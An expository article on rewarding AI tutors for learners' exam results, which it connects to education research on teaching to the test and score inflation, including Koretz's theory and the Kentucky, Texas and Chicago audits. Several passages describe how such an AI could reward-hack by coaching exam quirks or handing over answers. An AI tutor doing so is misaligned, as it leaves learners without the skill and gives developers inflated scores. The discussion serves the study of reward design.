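# Teaching to the test and score inflation when an AI is rewarded for human exam results

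## What does it mean to reward an AI for a person's exam results?

An exam-rewarded AI is an AI whose training reward is the exam result of a person it has taught or informed. The AI explains a subject to that person, the learner, who then sits an exam without the AI's help. Training adjusts the AI to raise the learner's mark. Education researchers use rewards of this kind to build automatic tutors. In AI safety, a 2017 proposal uses the same reward to train an AI to help people understand the facts, since a statement can be true and still might leave them with no understanding.

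In the summer of 2026, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues ran an experiment close to this arrangement with 2,383 participants (*StudentBench*, 2026). Participants with an AI tutor for mathematics first answered 27 questions modelled on the GRE, a standardized test for admission to graduate and business schools. They then spent an hour with a chatbot that had a record of all their answers, and finally answered 27 new questions alone. Across the mathematics and verbal halves of the study, people with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos, or one and a half to two more right answers out of 27.

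Northcutt and colleagues told the chatbots in their instructions that their goal was the student's score on the second test, but did not train them on those scores. If they had, the chatbots would have been exam-rewarded AIs in the full sense. The instructions also included a claim that, if true, would ease worries about teaching to the test: since the AI would never see the second test, "the only reliable way to raise that score is to genuinely teach" the concepts behind it.

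### Two reasons for wanting such a reward

A language model with only the usual training makes a poor tutor. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons. The texts a model learns from mostly put an answer directly after a question, and later tuning on human preferences rewards help in the very next reply, which penalises a model for holding the answer back while a student works. Developers can write rules of good teaching into the prompt, but no prompt covers every judgement a teacher has to make. They can also train the model on tutoring transcripts, but the model then loses some of its own ability to solve problems. Rewarding the model for the student's outcome avoids both problems, because the developer doesn't need to know in advance which teaching moves work.

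Some systems of this kind learned from real students. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built a guide for children of about 9 to 12 who were learning the concept of volume. The guide chose among four responses: a direct hint, a guiding question, general encouragement or a smiley. Its reward was mainly the child's gain between two eight-question tests, with a tiny deduction for each hint, a small bonus whenever the child marked a reply as helpful, and a deduction of eight points if the child quit. Overall, the children's improvement was not statistically significantly greater than that of a control group without the guide, though those with the lowest starting scores benefited most. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) describes a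 tutoring policy with a similar reward, trained on the logs of 2,716 students from 13 semesters of classes.

Teaching thousands of real students is slow and expensive, and a tutor that composes its own sentences has far more to learn than one that picks from four responses. Recent work therefore relies on simulated learners, which are models that stand in for the person. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) paired a tutor model with a student model. The two discussed a mathematics problem, and the student model then attempted it several times. The share of correct attempts became the main part of the tutor's reward. In *StudentSim* (2026), a simulated chess player reads the tutor's guidance and revises its move, and the quality of the revised move sets the reward.

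Researchers also use unaided exams to check whether a tutor helped. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, with an algorithm that adapted the sequence of practice problems to each student. Scores on the final exam, which students took without assistance, rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Developers who already use exam scores to evaluate a tutor could easily use them to reward it too.

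In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a post of 6 February 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that getting the truth out of an AI is conceptually the easy part, since one can have it report some formal property of its own model of the world. The harder part is making sure a person understands the report. A true report may mislead. For example, an AI could correctly state that a plan will lower the incidence of cancer, but leave out that this is because everyone will be dead. A report may also be incomprehensible. Armstrong's example is a claim that ratios between several proteins, including FtsZ and Pikachurin, "will rise in proportion to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit", which is useless to a layman and of little more use to an expert.

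The two faults can also occur together. Suppose the designers have a good formal definition of "humans have cancer" but none of "humans are still alive". They will learn that the plan ends cancer but be unable to work out whether anyone survives it.

Armstrong's answer was to test the listener instead of the statement. Someone who has understood a thing can answer questions about it, so the AI should earn its reward by leaving a human able to answer them correctly. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, similarly judge understanding, in people and machines, solely by how well an agent answers questions within a set scope. They require a good average and no ridiculous answers, but they allow the agent to be wrong sometimes or to admit that it does not know. A plain mark falls by the same amount for a ridiculous error as for a near miss.

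### The reward written out

The basic version of Armstrong's scheme needs one AI, one learner and one question. The designers fix a question pool, Q, which is the full set of questions from which exam questions come. The AI talks to the learner. A random draw then picks a question q from the pool, the learner answers it, and the AI receives

R = 1 if the answer is right, R = 0 if it is wrong.

Nobody could sit down and answer a billion questions, as Armstrong points out, but anybody can answer one question out of a billion. Before the draw, the reward that the AI can expect is

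E[R] = Σ w(q) · p(q), summed over every q in Q.

Here w(q) is the chance that question q is drawn, and p(q) is the chance that the learner gets q right after this conversation. If every question is equally likely to be drawn, E[R] is the average mark the learner would get on the whole pool. So the AI's expected reward rises with each question in the pool that the learner becomes able to answer, even though the learner faces only one.

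This formula also pays the AI for whatever the learner knew beforehand. Builders of tutors usually correct for that with a test before the lesson. Macina and colleagues, for instance, divide the improvement by the room for improvement:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A learner who rises from 40 to 70 percent has covered half the distance to a perfect score, so the gain is 0.5. If the learner gets worse, the gain is the plain difference between the two scores. This correction makes lessons with strong and weak learners comparable, but it doesn't widen what the exam covers.

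The AI must not know the test question q while it teaches, and it must stop communicating with the learner once they have seen q. Otherwise it can supply the answer, and a correct response doesn't show whether the learner can answer the other questions in the pool. Armstrong thinks the whole set-up fails without these conditions. They are easy enough to impose with human learners. Northcutt and colleagues never gave their chatbots the second test and forbade them to speculate about its content.

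Still, an AI that doesn't know the exam questions may know what sort of questions to expect. In *StudentBench*, expert tutors matched every question on the first test to one on the second with the same format, subtopic and difficulty, and the chatbots had the whole first test. Ruan and colleagues used two tests that were identical except for the numbers. In both studies, the AI could tailor its teaching to the second test without having its questions in advance.

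Keeping the tutor's help out of the exam takes more care when the learner is a simulation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had the student model attempt the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in its context, the text a model reads before it responds. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student model could copy it during the exam. Macina and colleagues observe that telling the answer is then the easiest way to raise the reward. In their own design, they replace all the tutor's words with a placeholder before the exam and test the student model on a rewritten version of the problem.

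### What the mark is supposed to show

Hardly anyone cares about q for its own sake. A GRE score matters to a university because it is supposed to show how well the applicant reasons with numbers or texts in general, even on problems that no GRE has contained. The wider knowledge or skill that people take a score to show is the target of inference. In the cancer case, the target is a correct idea of what the world will be like if the plan goes ahead, including things nobody thought to ask about.

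The pool of exam questions is normally much narrower than the target knowledge, but it can also include much that lies outside it. Armstrong's follow-up, *Understanding the important facts* (2 June 2017), acknowledges that his scheme rewards an AI for a person's understanding of many variables, most of them pointless from a human point of view. A learner might do well on questions about air pressure in Antarctica without knowing whether the world in question still contains free humans.

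Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds what the rise in the target of inference warrants. Suppose a learner's exam score rises from 50 to 60 percent, but a far longer test of everything the exam stands for would have shown a rise from 50 to 53. Three of the ten points gained reflect real improvement, and the other seven are inflation. Scores can be inflated even when nobody cheats and the learner gives every correct answer unaided.

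One common source of inflation is teaching to the test, which means shaping instruction to the particular exam. Some of this is good teaching, since a tutor who spends an hour on fractions because they are on the exam leaves the learner better at fractions. Scores become inflated when that hour replaces work on a part of the target that the exam doesn't cover, or when the tutor drills quirks of the exam that have no bearing on the target.

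Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, would push an AI in that direction. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have the tutor hold eight complete dialogues about the same problem. They then compare the rewards and adjust the model so that what the tutor said in the higher-reward dialogues becomes more likely and what it said in the lower-reward ones becomes less likely. The adjustment treats everything the tutor said in a dialogue equally, whether the student succeeded because the tutor asked a good question or because it gave away the answer.

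Reward hacking is when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. An AI rewarded for exam results would be reward hacking if it led the learner to the right answer without teaching the knowledge that the answer is supposed to show. Northcutt and colleagues kept their second test away from the chatbots for this reason.

Social science had a version of the same idea decades earlier. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. Campbell himself applied it to schools, arguing that achievement tests may be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but lose that value once scores become the goal of teaching.

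The first failure Armstrong mentions is teaching to the test. If the exam has only a few questions, he writes, the AI can have its human memorise a few meaningless answers. He proposed safeguards, including a very large pool of questions and a second AI that rewords them. But his argument for exams is that passing them is a necessary component of true understanding, which means only that people who understand can answer. The AI is rewarded for any correct answer, however the learner arrived at it, so the designers also need the converse to be true, that people who can answer understand.

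It may be fair to assume that a higher mark means more understanding when the student's teacher has no particular stake in the result. That assumption is much less safe when an AI tutor has been trained over thousands of dialogues to do whatever raises the mark. Macina and colleagues, who have trained tutors in this way, call a reward for learning gains the "right objective for a tutoring model and, on its own, an insufficient one".

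## How can a score rise without the skill?

Every exam tests only a small sample of what it is meant to measure. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine that wants to hire student interns with good vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows far too many words to test them all, so the editor picks, say, 40. Those words are useful only because an applicant who knows most of them probably also knows most of the thousands left out. If a friend gets hold of the list and teaches it to one applicant the night before, that applicant gets full marks, but their vocabulary has grown by at most 40 words.

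*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) gives a general account of how this happens in schools, where a teacher under pressure to raise scores takes the friend's role. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) restates it briefly. The account has become the standard theory of score inflation, and *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) treats it as Campbell's law applied to high-stakes tests.

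### Test weights and inference weights

Koretz and Béguin start from "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for every aspect of a learner's performance that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Examples include multiplying fractions and being at ease with multiple-choice questions.

Write π₁, π₂, ..., πₙ for how well the learner performs on each element. The score ζ is then some function of them:

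ζ = f(π₁, π₂, ..., πₙ).

The test weight of element i is the partial derivative of the score with respect to it:

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ.

The test weight λᵢ is how fast the score rises when the learner gets slightly better at element i and nothing else changes. An element the exam never tests has a test weight of zero. In Armstrong's scheme the score is the expected reward, Σ w(q) · p(q), so the test weight of a skill is Σ w(q) · ∂p(q)/∂πᵢ. A skill has a large test weight if it helps with many questions in the pool, or with the ones most likely to come up.

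Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target of inference. Koretz and Béguin warn that these weights are usually vague and that nobody can readily put them into mathematics. It helps to pretend otherwise for a moment. Suppose that inference weights are numbers ωᵢ, that the score is a simple weighted sum, and that each set of weights adds up to one. If teaching changes each element by Δπᵢ, then

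inflation = Σ λᵢ · Δπᵢ − Σ ωᵢ · Δπᵢ = Σ (λᵢ − ωᵢ) · Δπᵢ.

A score becomes inflated when improvement is concentrated on elements that count for more in the exam than in the target. If every element improves by the same amount, the differences in weight cancel out, so a mismatch in weights does not inflate the score by itself.

An exam can measure a skill well for years and then stop doing so once people are rewarded for the results. When little depends on the score, learners who are good at one part of a subject tend to be good at the others, so leaving parts off the exam adds only some random error. High stakes can break that correlation because learners then improve at the parts on the exam but not at the rest.

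Comparing the two sets of weights sorts the elements into three groups:

- Tested elements matter to the target and appear in the exam, though not always in the right proportion. In one test that Koretz or Béguin examined, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because the algebra questions often happened to use it.
- Implicit elements matter to the target, but the exam omits them. For a broad target this group is always very large. Even an exam that covers every official standard uses only a few of the many forms in which each standard could appear.
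- Irrelevant elements affect the score but have an inference weight of zero. Question format is the obvious case, but there are subtler ones. A test writer may always draw straight-line graphs with a positive slope and a positive intercept, although nobody meant to test only those.

Real exams differ from the standards they are meant to test. Ho and Polikoff describe a 2011 comparison of 138 pairs of American state standards and tests. The tests routinely overemphasized some content and left out certain areas year after year. Sometimes 20 to 25 percent of a test's content was not in that grade's standards.

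### Reallocation

A teacher who wants higher scores can spend more time on content that counts for a lot on the test and less on content that counts for little. This is called reallocation, and it happens between subjects when a school moves hours from subjects without an exam to subjects with one, and within a subject when a teacher drops a topic that never comes up on the exam.

A class that spends extra time on fractions does get better at them, and its marks on the fractions questions are accurate. The error arises when someone treats the total mark on the tested topics as a measure of the whole subject, including the topics the class gave up to make time for fractions.

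Some reallocation does no harm. If a teacher has been spending two hours in ten on a pet topic that has no bearing on the target, moving those hours to fractions raises both the score and the learners' mastery. Much of school reform depends on this effect. Officials write standards, build an exam to match, and hope that teachers will follow. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, treat aligning lessons with a test as something that can improve teaching or damage it. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, accept that reallocation can be beneficial but say it inflates scores if teachers omit or play down content that is important to the inference.

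Whether a score is inflated therefore depends on what people take it to show. Moving an hour of teaching from history to mathematics does not inflate the mathematics score as a measure of mathematics, but it misleads a parent who reads that score as a sign of how well the school educates children overall.

### Coaching

Coaching means teaching details of the exam that don't matter to the skill it is meant to measure. Koretz and Béguin call coaching non-substantive when it teaches a quirk of the exam, such as its format, and substantive when it teaches real content that is too narrow to matter to anyone drawing conclusions from the score.

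Their best-known example comes from a 2002 preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade exam. The Pythagorean theorem states that in a right-angled triangle with shorter sides a and b and longest side c, a² + b² = c². Most values of a and b make c a square root that students cannot work out by hand, so test writers choose triangles with whole-number sides. The book therefore advises students to memorise two "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples.

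The advice to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 is good if all one wants is marks. Asked for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 6 and 8, a coached student recognises 3 and 4 doubled and writes 10, without squaring anything. Of the eleven right-angled triangles with whole-number sides and a longest side of 30 or less, eight are multiples of those two ratios. But if the short sides are 5 and 7, the answer is √74, or about 8.6, and the ratios don't help. A student who has learned only the ratios may not know that the angle matters. If sides of 3 and 4 meet at 60 degrees, the third side is about 3.6, not 5. As Koretz and colleagues put it in their 2016 study, the student can answer the exam question correctly without learning the theorem or being able to apply it in real life.

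Process of elimination is more general. The student strikes out the options that look wrong and guesses among the rest. A student who can rule out two of four options has a 50 percent chance of a mark instead of 25, without being able to solve the problem. Striking out an absurd answer takes some sense of the subject, so the extra marks reflect some knowledge. But the method doesn't help outside a multiple-choice exam, because real problems don't come with a list of possible answers.

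Scores on written answers can also rise without the skill. Markers usually work from a rubric, a list of the features that earn credit, and teachers can teach to the list. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher from a 1995 study by Stecher and Mitchell who said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The choice of rubric is often partly arbitrary, so students practise the features on the list and neglect others that matter as much.

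The same Massachusetts book also contains a case of substantive coaching. It tells students that the exam often tests the "third side rule", that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. The rule is true and useful, but if the exam's writers just picked it from many similar facts to represent plane geometry, a student who has drilled it will look better at plane geometry than they are.

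Koretz and Béguin concede that the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague, but in theory the two bias results differently. Reallocation distorts only the total mark and leaves the mark on each tested topic accurate. Coaching distorts the topic marks as well. The student who memorised 3:4:5, for example, gets a misleading mark for the Pythagorean theorem itself. If an exam board published separate marks for each topic, readers could see which topics went untested, but the marks for coached topics would still be distorted.

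There is some direct evidence that the surface of a question matters this much. Koretz and Béguin cite 2004 research on GRE mathematics questions, which found that questions sharing both content and style with other questions were generally easier for examinees than questions sharing only the mathematical content. The second test in *StudentBench* matched the first in format as well as subtopic, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity with the style. A 1986 review, *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects*, pooled ten studies and found that the benefit of preparation was strongly related to question format and to the length and complexity of the directions.

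Only part of that benefit is inflation. A student who knows the mathematics but misreads complicated directions gets a score that is too low, and an hour of practice corrects it. Practice with the format becomes inflation when it pushes the score above what the student's knowledge of mathematics justifies.

People disagree about whether format belongs to the target. In 2001 the board that governs NAEP, the American national assessment, asked a panel whether NAEP should serve as a check on the states' own exams. The panel argued that the two might show different gains because they differ in ways such as format and difficulty, and that such differences in gains should not count against a state's results. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel mistook the design of the exam for the target. If nobody cares about the format, then a gain that disappears when the format changes was not a gain in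 what people do care about. That seems right, as long as both formats give students who know the material a fair chance to show it.

### Memorised answers and cheating

Recall drill, in which the learner repeats questions and answers until the answers come automatically, is a sensible way to teach the multiplication table or a list of French verbs, because recalling the answer is the skill. It becomes coaching when the answer is meant to show that the learner can use a method. Armstrong worries about the extreme case, in which a human memorises a few meaningless answers that make up the whole score but almost none of the target skill.

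The education website Reading Rockets reports an example from a school district that relied heavily on drilling test questions. Given "87 − 24 =" with a choice of answers, 83 percent of students chose correctly. Only 66 percent could answer "Subtract 24 from 87" when they had to supply the number. Drill may not explain the whole gap. If the multiple-choice question had four options and the students who didn't know the answer guessed at random, guessing alone would have raised 66 percent to about 75.

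Koretz and Béguin distinguish cheating from both reallocation and coaching. Coaching changes the learner's performance, if only on something trivial, and the exam then records that change. When a teacher corrects the answer sheets afterwards, the score ζ goes up while every π stays the same. Leaked questions fall between coaching and cheating. The learner answers without help, but has learned one answer with an enormous test weight and no inference weight. Armstrong's conditions block this kind of leak, but they don't prevent coaching.

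*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this line of research, argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whatever the stakes. Poor security surely contributes, since a teacher who has seen the questions can teach them. But it can't be the full explanation, because when exams resemble earlier ones, old papers are enough to show that memorising 3:4:5 will help.

### A worked example

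Suppose a subject consists of four equally important skills, and the exam tests two of them and gives them equal weight. The inference weights are ¼ for each skill. The test weights are ½ for each tested skill and zero for the others. A teacher has ten hours, and each hour raises the learner's level in one skill by 4 points, for a total of 40 points. True mastery is the average over all four skills, so it rises by 40/4 = 10 points however the teacher divides the time.

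If the teacher spreads the hours evenly, each skill gets two and a half hours and rises by 10 points. The score, the average of the two tested skills, also rises by 10. If the teacher instead spends five hours on each tested skill, both rise by 20, and so does the score. Mastery, the average of all four skills, rises by (20 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 10. The learner has learned as much as under the even plan, but half of the score gain is inflation, and this teacher looks twice as effective as a colleague who covered everything.

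Adding a format trick that is worth 5 points on the exam and takes almost no time to teach raises the score gain to 25 points and leaves the mastery gain at 10. The trick would increase the score gain even if it took one of the ten hours to teach. The other nine hours would add 18 points and the trick 5, for a total of 23, compared with 20 for ten hours spent on the tested skills. Mastery would rise by only 9.

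So far the neglected skills have stayed the same. If each instead drops by 10 points for lack of practice, mastery rises by (20 + 20 − 10 − 10)/4 = 5 points.

| How the teacher uses the ten hours | Rise in score | Rise in mastery | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over all four skills | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only on the two tested skills | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only on the tested skills, plus the format trick | 25 | 10 | 15 |
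| The same, with decay in the neglected skills | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The exam score rises by 25 points in both of the last two cases, although the learner improves half as much in one as in the other. If each neglected skill decayed by 20 points, mastery would not rise at all, but the score would still rise by 25.

### Why exams repeat themselves

Omitting half the subject from the exam doesn't alone produce the inflation in this example. Suppose the exam board picks the two tested skills at random after the teaching ends. Each skill then has an even chance of appearing, and counts for half the score if it does. An hour spent on any skill adds 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 point to the expected score, the same as it adds to mastery. A teacher who covers only two skills may see the score rise by 20 points, by 10 or not at all, but the expected gain is 10, the same as for a teacher who covers all four.

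The inflation came from the teacher knowing which two skills to expect. Koretz and Béguin say the core problem is that exams predictably repeat the same choices of content and style. Ho and Polikoff add that selecting content at random offers no protection if the selection then stays the same, because teachers and students will notice. They conclude that no test can simply be "worth teaching to" while it remains a predictable sample.

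Exam boards commonly repeat a block of questions from one year's paper in the next so that they can compare the two years. If marks go up, either the students have improved or the paper was easier, and the board uses the repeated block to tell which. If students do better on the block, the board counts the difference as a rise in proficiency. Otherwise, it attributes the higher marks on the rest of the paper to easier questions.

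That inference assumes that nobody has prepared for the repeated questions or similar ones. If teachers have prepared students for them, students do better on the block than their real progress warrants. The board's procedure for keeping scores comparable then shifts the whole scale upwards by an unknown amount, which inflates everyone's results.

Cost and habit also make exams predictable. Koretz and Béguin mention constraints of "time, money, or imagination". They describe how the Educational Testing Service, the organisation behind the GRE, worked on templates for producing close, interchangeable variants of a question. Such variants make papers more comparable but also easier to prepare for. Detailed official lists of what pupils in each grade should know also make preparation easier, because a narrow enough requirement leaves the writer with only one obvious question to ask.

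In a 2016 study, Koretz and colleagues compared several years of New York's mathematics questions and found that the same omissions, emphases and ways of presenting material kept returning. They describe four stages that can narrow what the exam covers. Officials choose which parts of the target go into the standards, and test writers choose which standards to test and how often. The wording of a standard and the design of a question may then narrow the coverage further. Teachers can aim their lessons at any of these choices that stays the same from year to year.

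### Why effort follows the measured task

A predictable exam gives teachers the opportunity to inflate scores. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the motive in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a general model of workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

In a simple version, a worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The worker's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The employer pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of the measured task. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises pay by α without changing the cost, so the worker keeps moving hours until the unmeasured task gets none. Any positive α has this effect, however small.

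Holmström and Milgrom show that if the employer needs both tasks done, and the worker will put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus, the best contract of this kind is a flat wage. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to favour either task and can divide the time as the employer asks. One of their examples was the debate over paying teachers by test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

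The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase effort on both. This sometimes happens in teaching. A learner who becomes fluent in arithmetic finds algebra easier, whether or not algebra is on the exam. Teachers also care about more than their bonus, so a small reward doesn't make them abandon an untested topic. Even so, Koretz and Béguin cite surveys in which many teachers said they had cut back on material that was missing from the test or given little weight.

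In the four-skill example, an hour on a tested skill adds 2 points to the score and an hour on an untested skill adds nothing. The same is true for an AI rewarded for exam results. The AI's equivalent of a flat wage is to drop the exam reward, but that leaves the developer with the ordinary language model, which tends to give the answer away. Making the reward smaller doesn't help either, because if the AI is rewarded only for the exam result, halving the reward for every lesson doesn't change which lesson is rewarded most.

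## What happened when human teachers were rewarded for scores?

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that teachers who earn a reward for scores will neglect whatever the exam leaves out. Real teachers may care too much about their students to do that, or may not know how to raise scores without teaching the subject. Researchers could test the prediction because many American states and cities attached rewards and penalties to exam results in the 1980s and 1990s. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) reports that by 2002, 18 states rewarded teachers and administrators for exemplary student performance, and 20 penalised school staff for poor performance.

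Most of the research compares scores on the rewarded exam with scores on an audit test, a separate test of roughly the same subject whose results have few or no consequences. In the United States the audit test is usually NAEP, the national assessment. Students who have become better at mathematics should score higher on both tests, so if scores rise only on the rewarded exam, the students have probably learned something that helps mainly with that exam.

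Tests use different scales, so researchers usually express gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the original group to above 62 percent of it. A gain of 0.75 moves the same student above 77 percent.

### A district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. Until the spring of 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labeled Test C. From 1987 it used a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools. The district's teachers had had no reason to prepare students for that test since 1986.

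The district reported scores as grade equivalents, measured in school years and months. A score of 3.7 was the level of an average American third-grader at the time of year when the district gave the test.

| Year | Test | Median school's mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Test C, as the official exam | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year as the official exam | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
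| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived and then climbed back. On the old test, the students of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986 in mathematics, although the two groups looked equally good in the official results.

That doesn't prove the students of 1990 knew less, because the students of 1986 had probably practised for Test C and their scores may have been inflated too. A better comparison uses the about 750 students who took both tests in the same spring. In mathematics, their median score was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C.

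To check whether the children had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave some of them a parallel version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The results differed by no more than two percentile points. Practice on the official test could have hidden some loss of effort, but only if the two effects cancelled almost exactly. The result also counts against leaked questions as the main cause, since the children did about as well on questions their teachers couldn't have seen.

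The researchers also wrote their own test, with the same content as Test B but in other formats, such as open questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because these formats may be harder for any student, the researchers first calibrated the new test in two districts that had no reason to prepare for Test B. After that correction, the students still scored lower on the new test than on the official test, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

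The reading results were less consistent. The median score fell by eight months when the district changed tests, and three years later it had recovered by only one month. The students who took both tests did about as well in reading on Test C as on Test B. So under the same pressure, the district seems to have inflated its mathematics scores much more than its reading scores.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, the essay that blames lax security, objects that this evidence comes from an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The objection is fair, because the study covered one grade in one place and outsiders can't judge how similar its two tests were. Later studies covered whole states and used a public audit test.

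### State exams and the national assessment

In the 1990s, Kentucky ran an exam system called KIRIS. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, schools that made significant gains received financial rewards, while schools whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise faced sanctions, up to a takeover. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported score gains in every subject area in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

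RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether these gains were real. It found that mathematics scores had risen roughly four times as much on KIRIS as on NAEP. An earlier review by Ronald Hambleton and others had found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but not at all on NAEP. According to the Hoover Institution, Kentucky's average on the ACT, a college admissions test, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly.

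At various times, KIRIS went beyond multiple-choice questions to include practical tasks and portfolios of students' mathematics work. Scores on an exam with such tasks can evidently still rise much faster than scores on NAEP.

Kentucky's reading scores also rose on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, but the state had left out some students with disabilities, so critics could suspect that the gain came from testing a stronger group. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported on a study that compared the excluded children with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test. The researcher concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. A state with badly inflated scores can therefore also be making progress, though the study doesn't show that the rewards caused the gain.

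In Texas, students had to pass the state exam to graduate from high school, and scores affected the evaluations and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the exam scores with the state's NAEP results.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state exam rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texan students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years, far more than students nationally. Their gains on the state exam were larger still.

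Klein and colleagues also compared the NAEP scores of fourth-graders in 1992 with those of eighth-graders in 1996, which roughly follows the same group of children. In mathematics, white students gained 56 points in Texas and 54 nationally, Black students gained 50 both in Texas and nationally, and Hispanic students gained 47 in Texas and 49 nationally. By this measure, Texas schools taught mathematics about as well as schools nationally.

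The gap between black and white students' average scores shrank substantially on the state exam but widened slightly on NAEP, so that by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the state exam. An easy state exam could explain some of this difference, because if many of the strongest students already have nearly full marks, weaker students can narrow the score gap without catching up in skill. But such a ceiling would also have held down the average gain on the state exam, so it can't explain why that gain was so large.

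The researchers had first become suspicious because of results from 20 Texan schools, where they gave about 2,000 fifth-graders three other tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers and a science test in which the children did experiments. Students who did well on the state exam tended to do well on these tests too, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). But when the researchers compared schools' averages, the correlations between the state exam and the other tests nearly vanished, ranging from −0.07 to 0.21. The schools' averages on the three other tests correlated strongly with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88.

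One would expect this if some schools prepared for the exam much more intensively than others. Such preparation raises scores across a whole school, so it leaves the ranking of students within the school mostly unchanged but distorts comparisons between schools, which are the ones that matter for rewarding staff. Klein and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from 20 schools that they hadn't chosen to represent the state, and say they don't know what caused the discrepancies in Texas as a whole. They consider narrow preparation a plausible cause because Texas published its questions every year and then set very similar ones.

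In New York, the gap between gains on the state exam and gains on NAEP was even wider. Koretz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the average score on the state's eighth-grade mathematics exam rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of a new testing programme as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. They also reported that the state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the exams less predictable.

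They also cite several studies in which gains on state exams were two to six times as large as those on NAEP. If NAEP captured all the real progress, inflation would account for half of the state exam gain in the mildest case and five-sixths in the worst. The inflated share would be smaller if students also learned worthwhile things that NAEP doesn't test. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob found considerable inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

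### Chicago, question by question

Comparing two tests shows which one students improved on more, but not what they got better at. In his study of Chicago, published in final form in 2005, Jacob looked at the individual questions.

In 1996–97, Chicago began attaching consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice exam that the city had used for years. Children in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached the national norm in reading, and its teachers and administrators could lose their jobs if it didn't improve. In the first year, 71 elementary schools went on probation.

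Jacob used pre-policy results to predict how later students would have done without the policy, adjusting for their backgrounds, their earlier scores and the existing trend. By 2000, students scored about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 above it in reading. He found similar effects, roughly 0.35 and 0.25, when he compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy.

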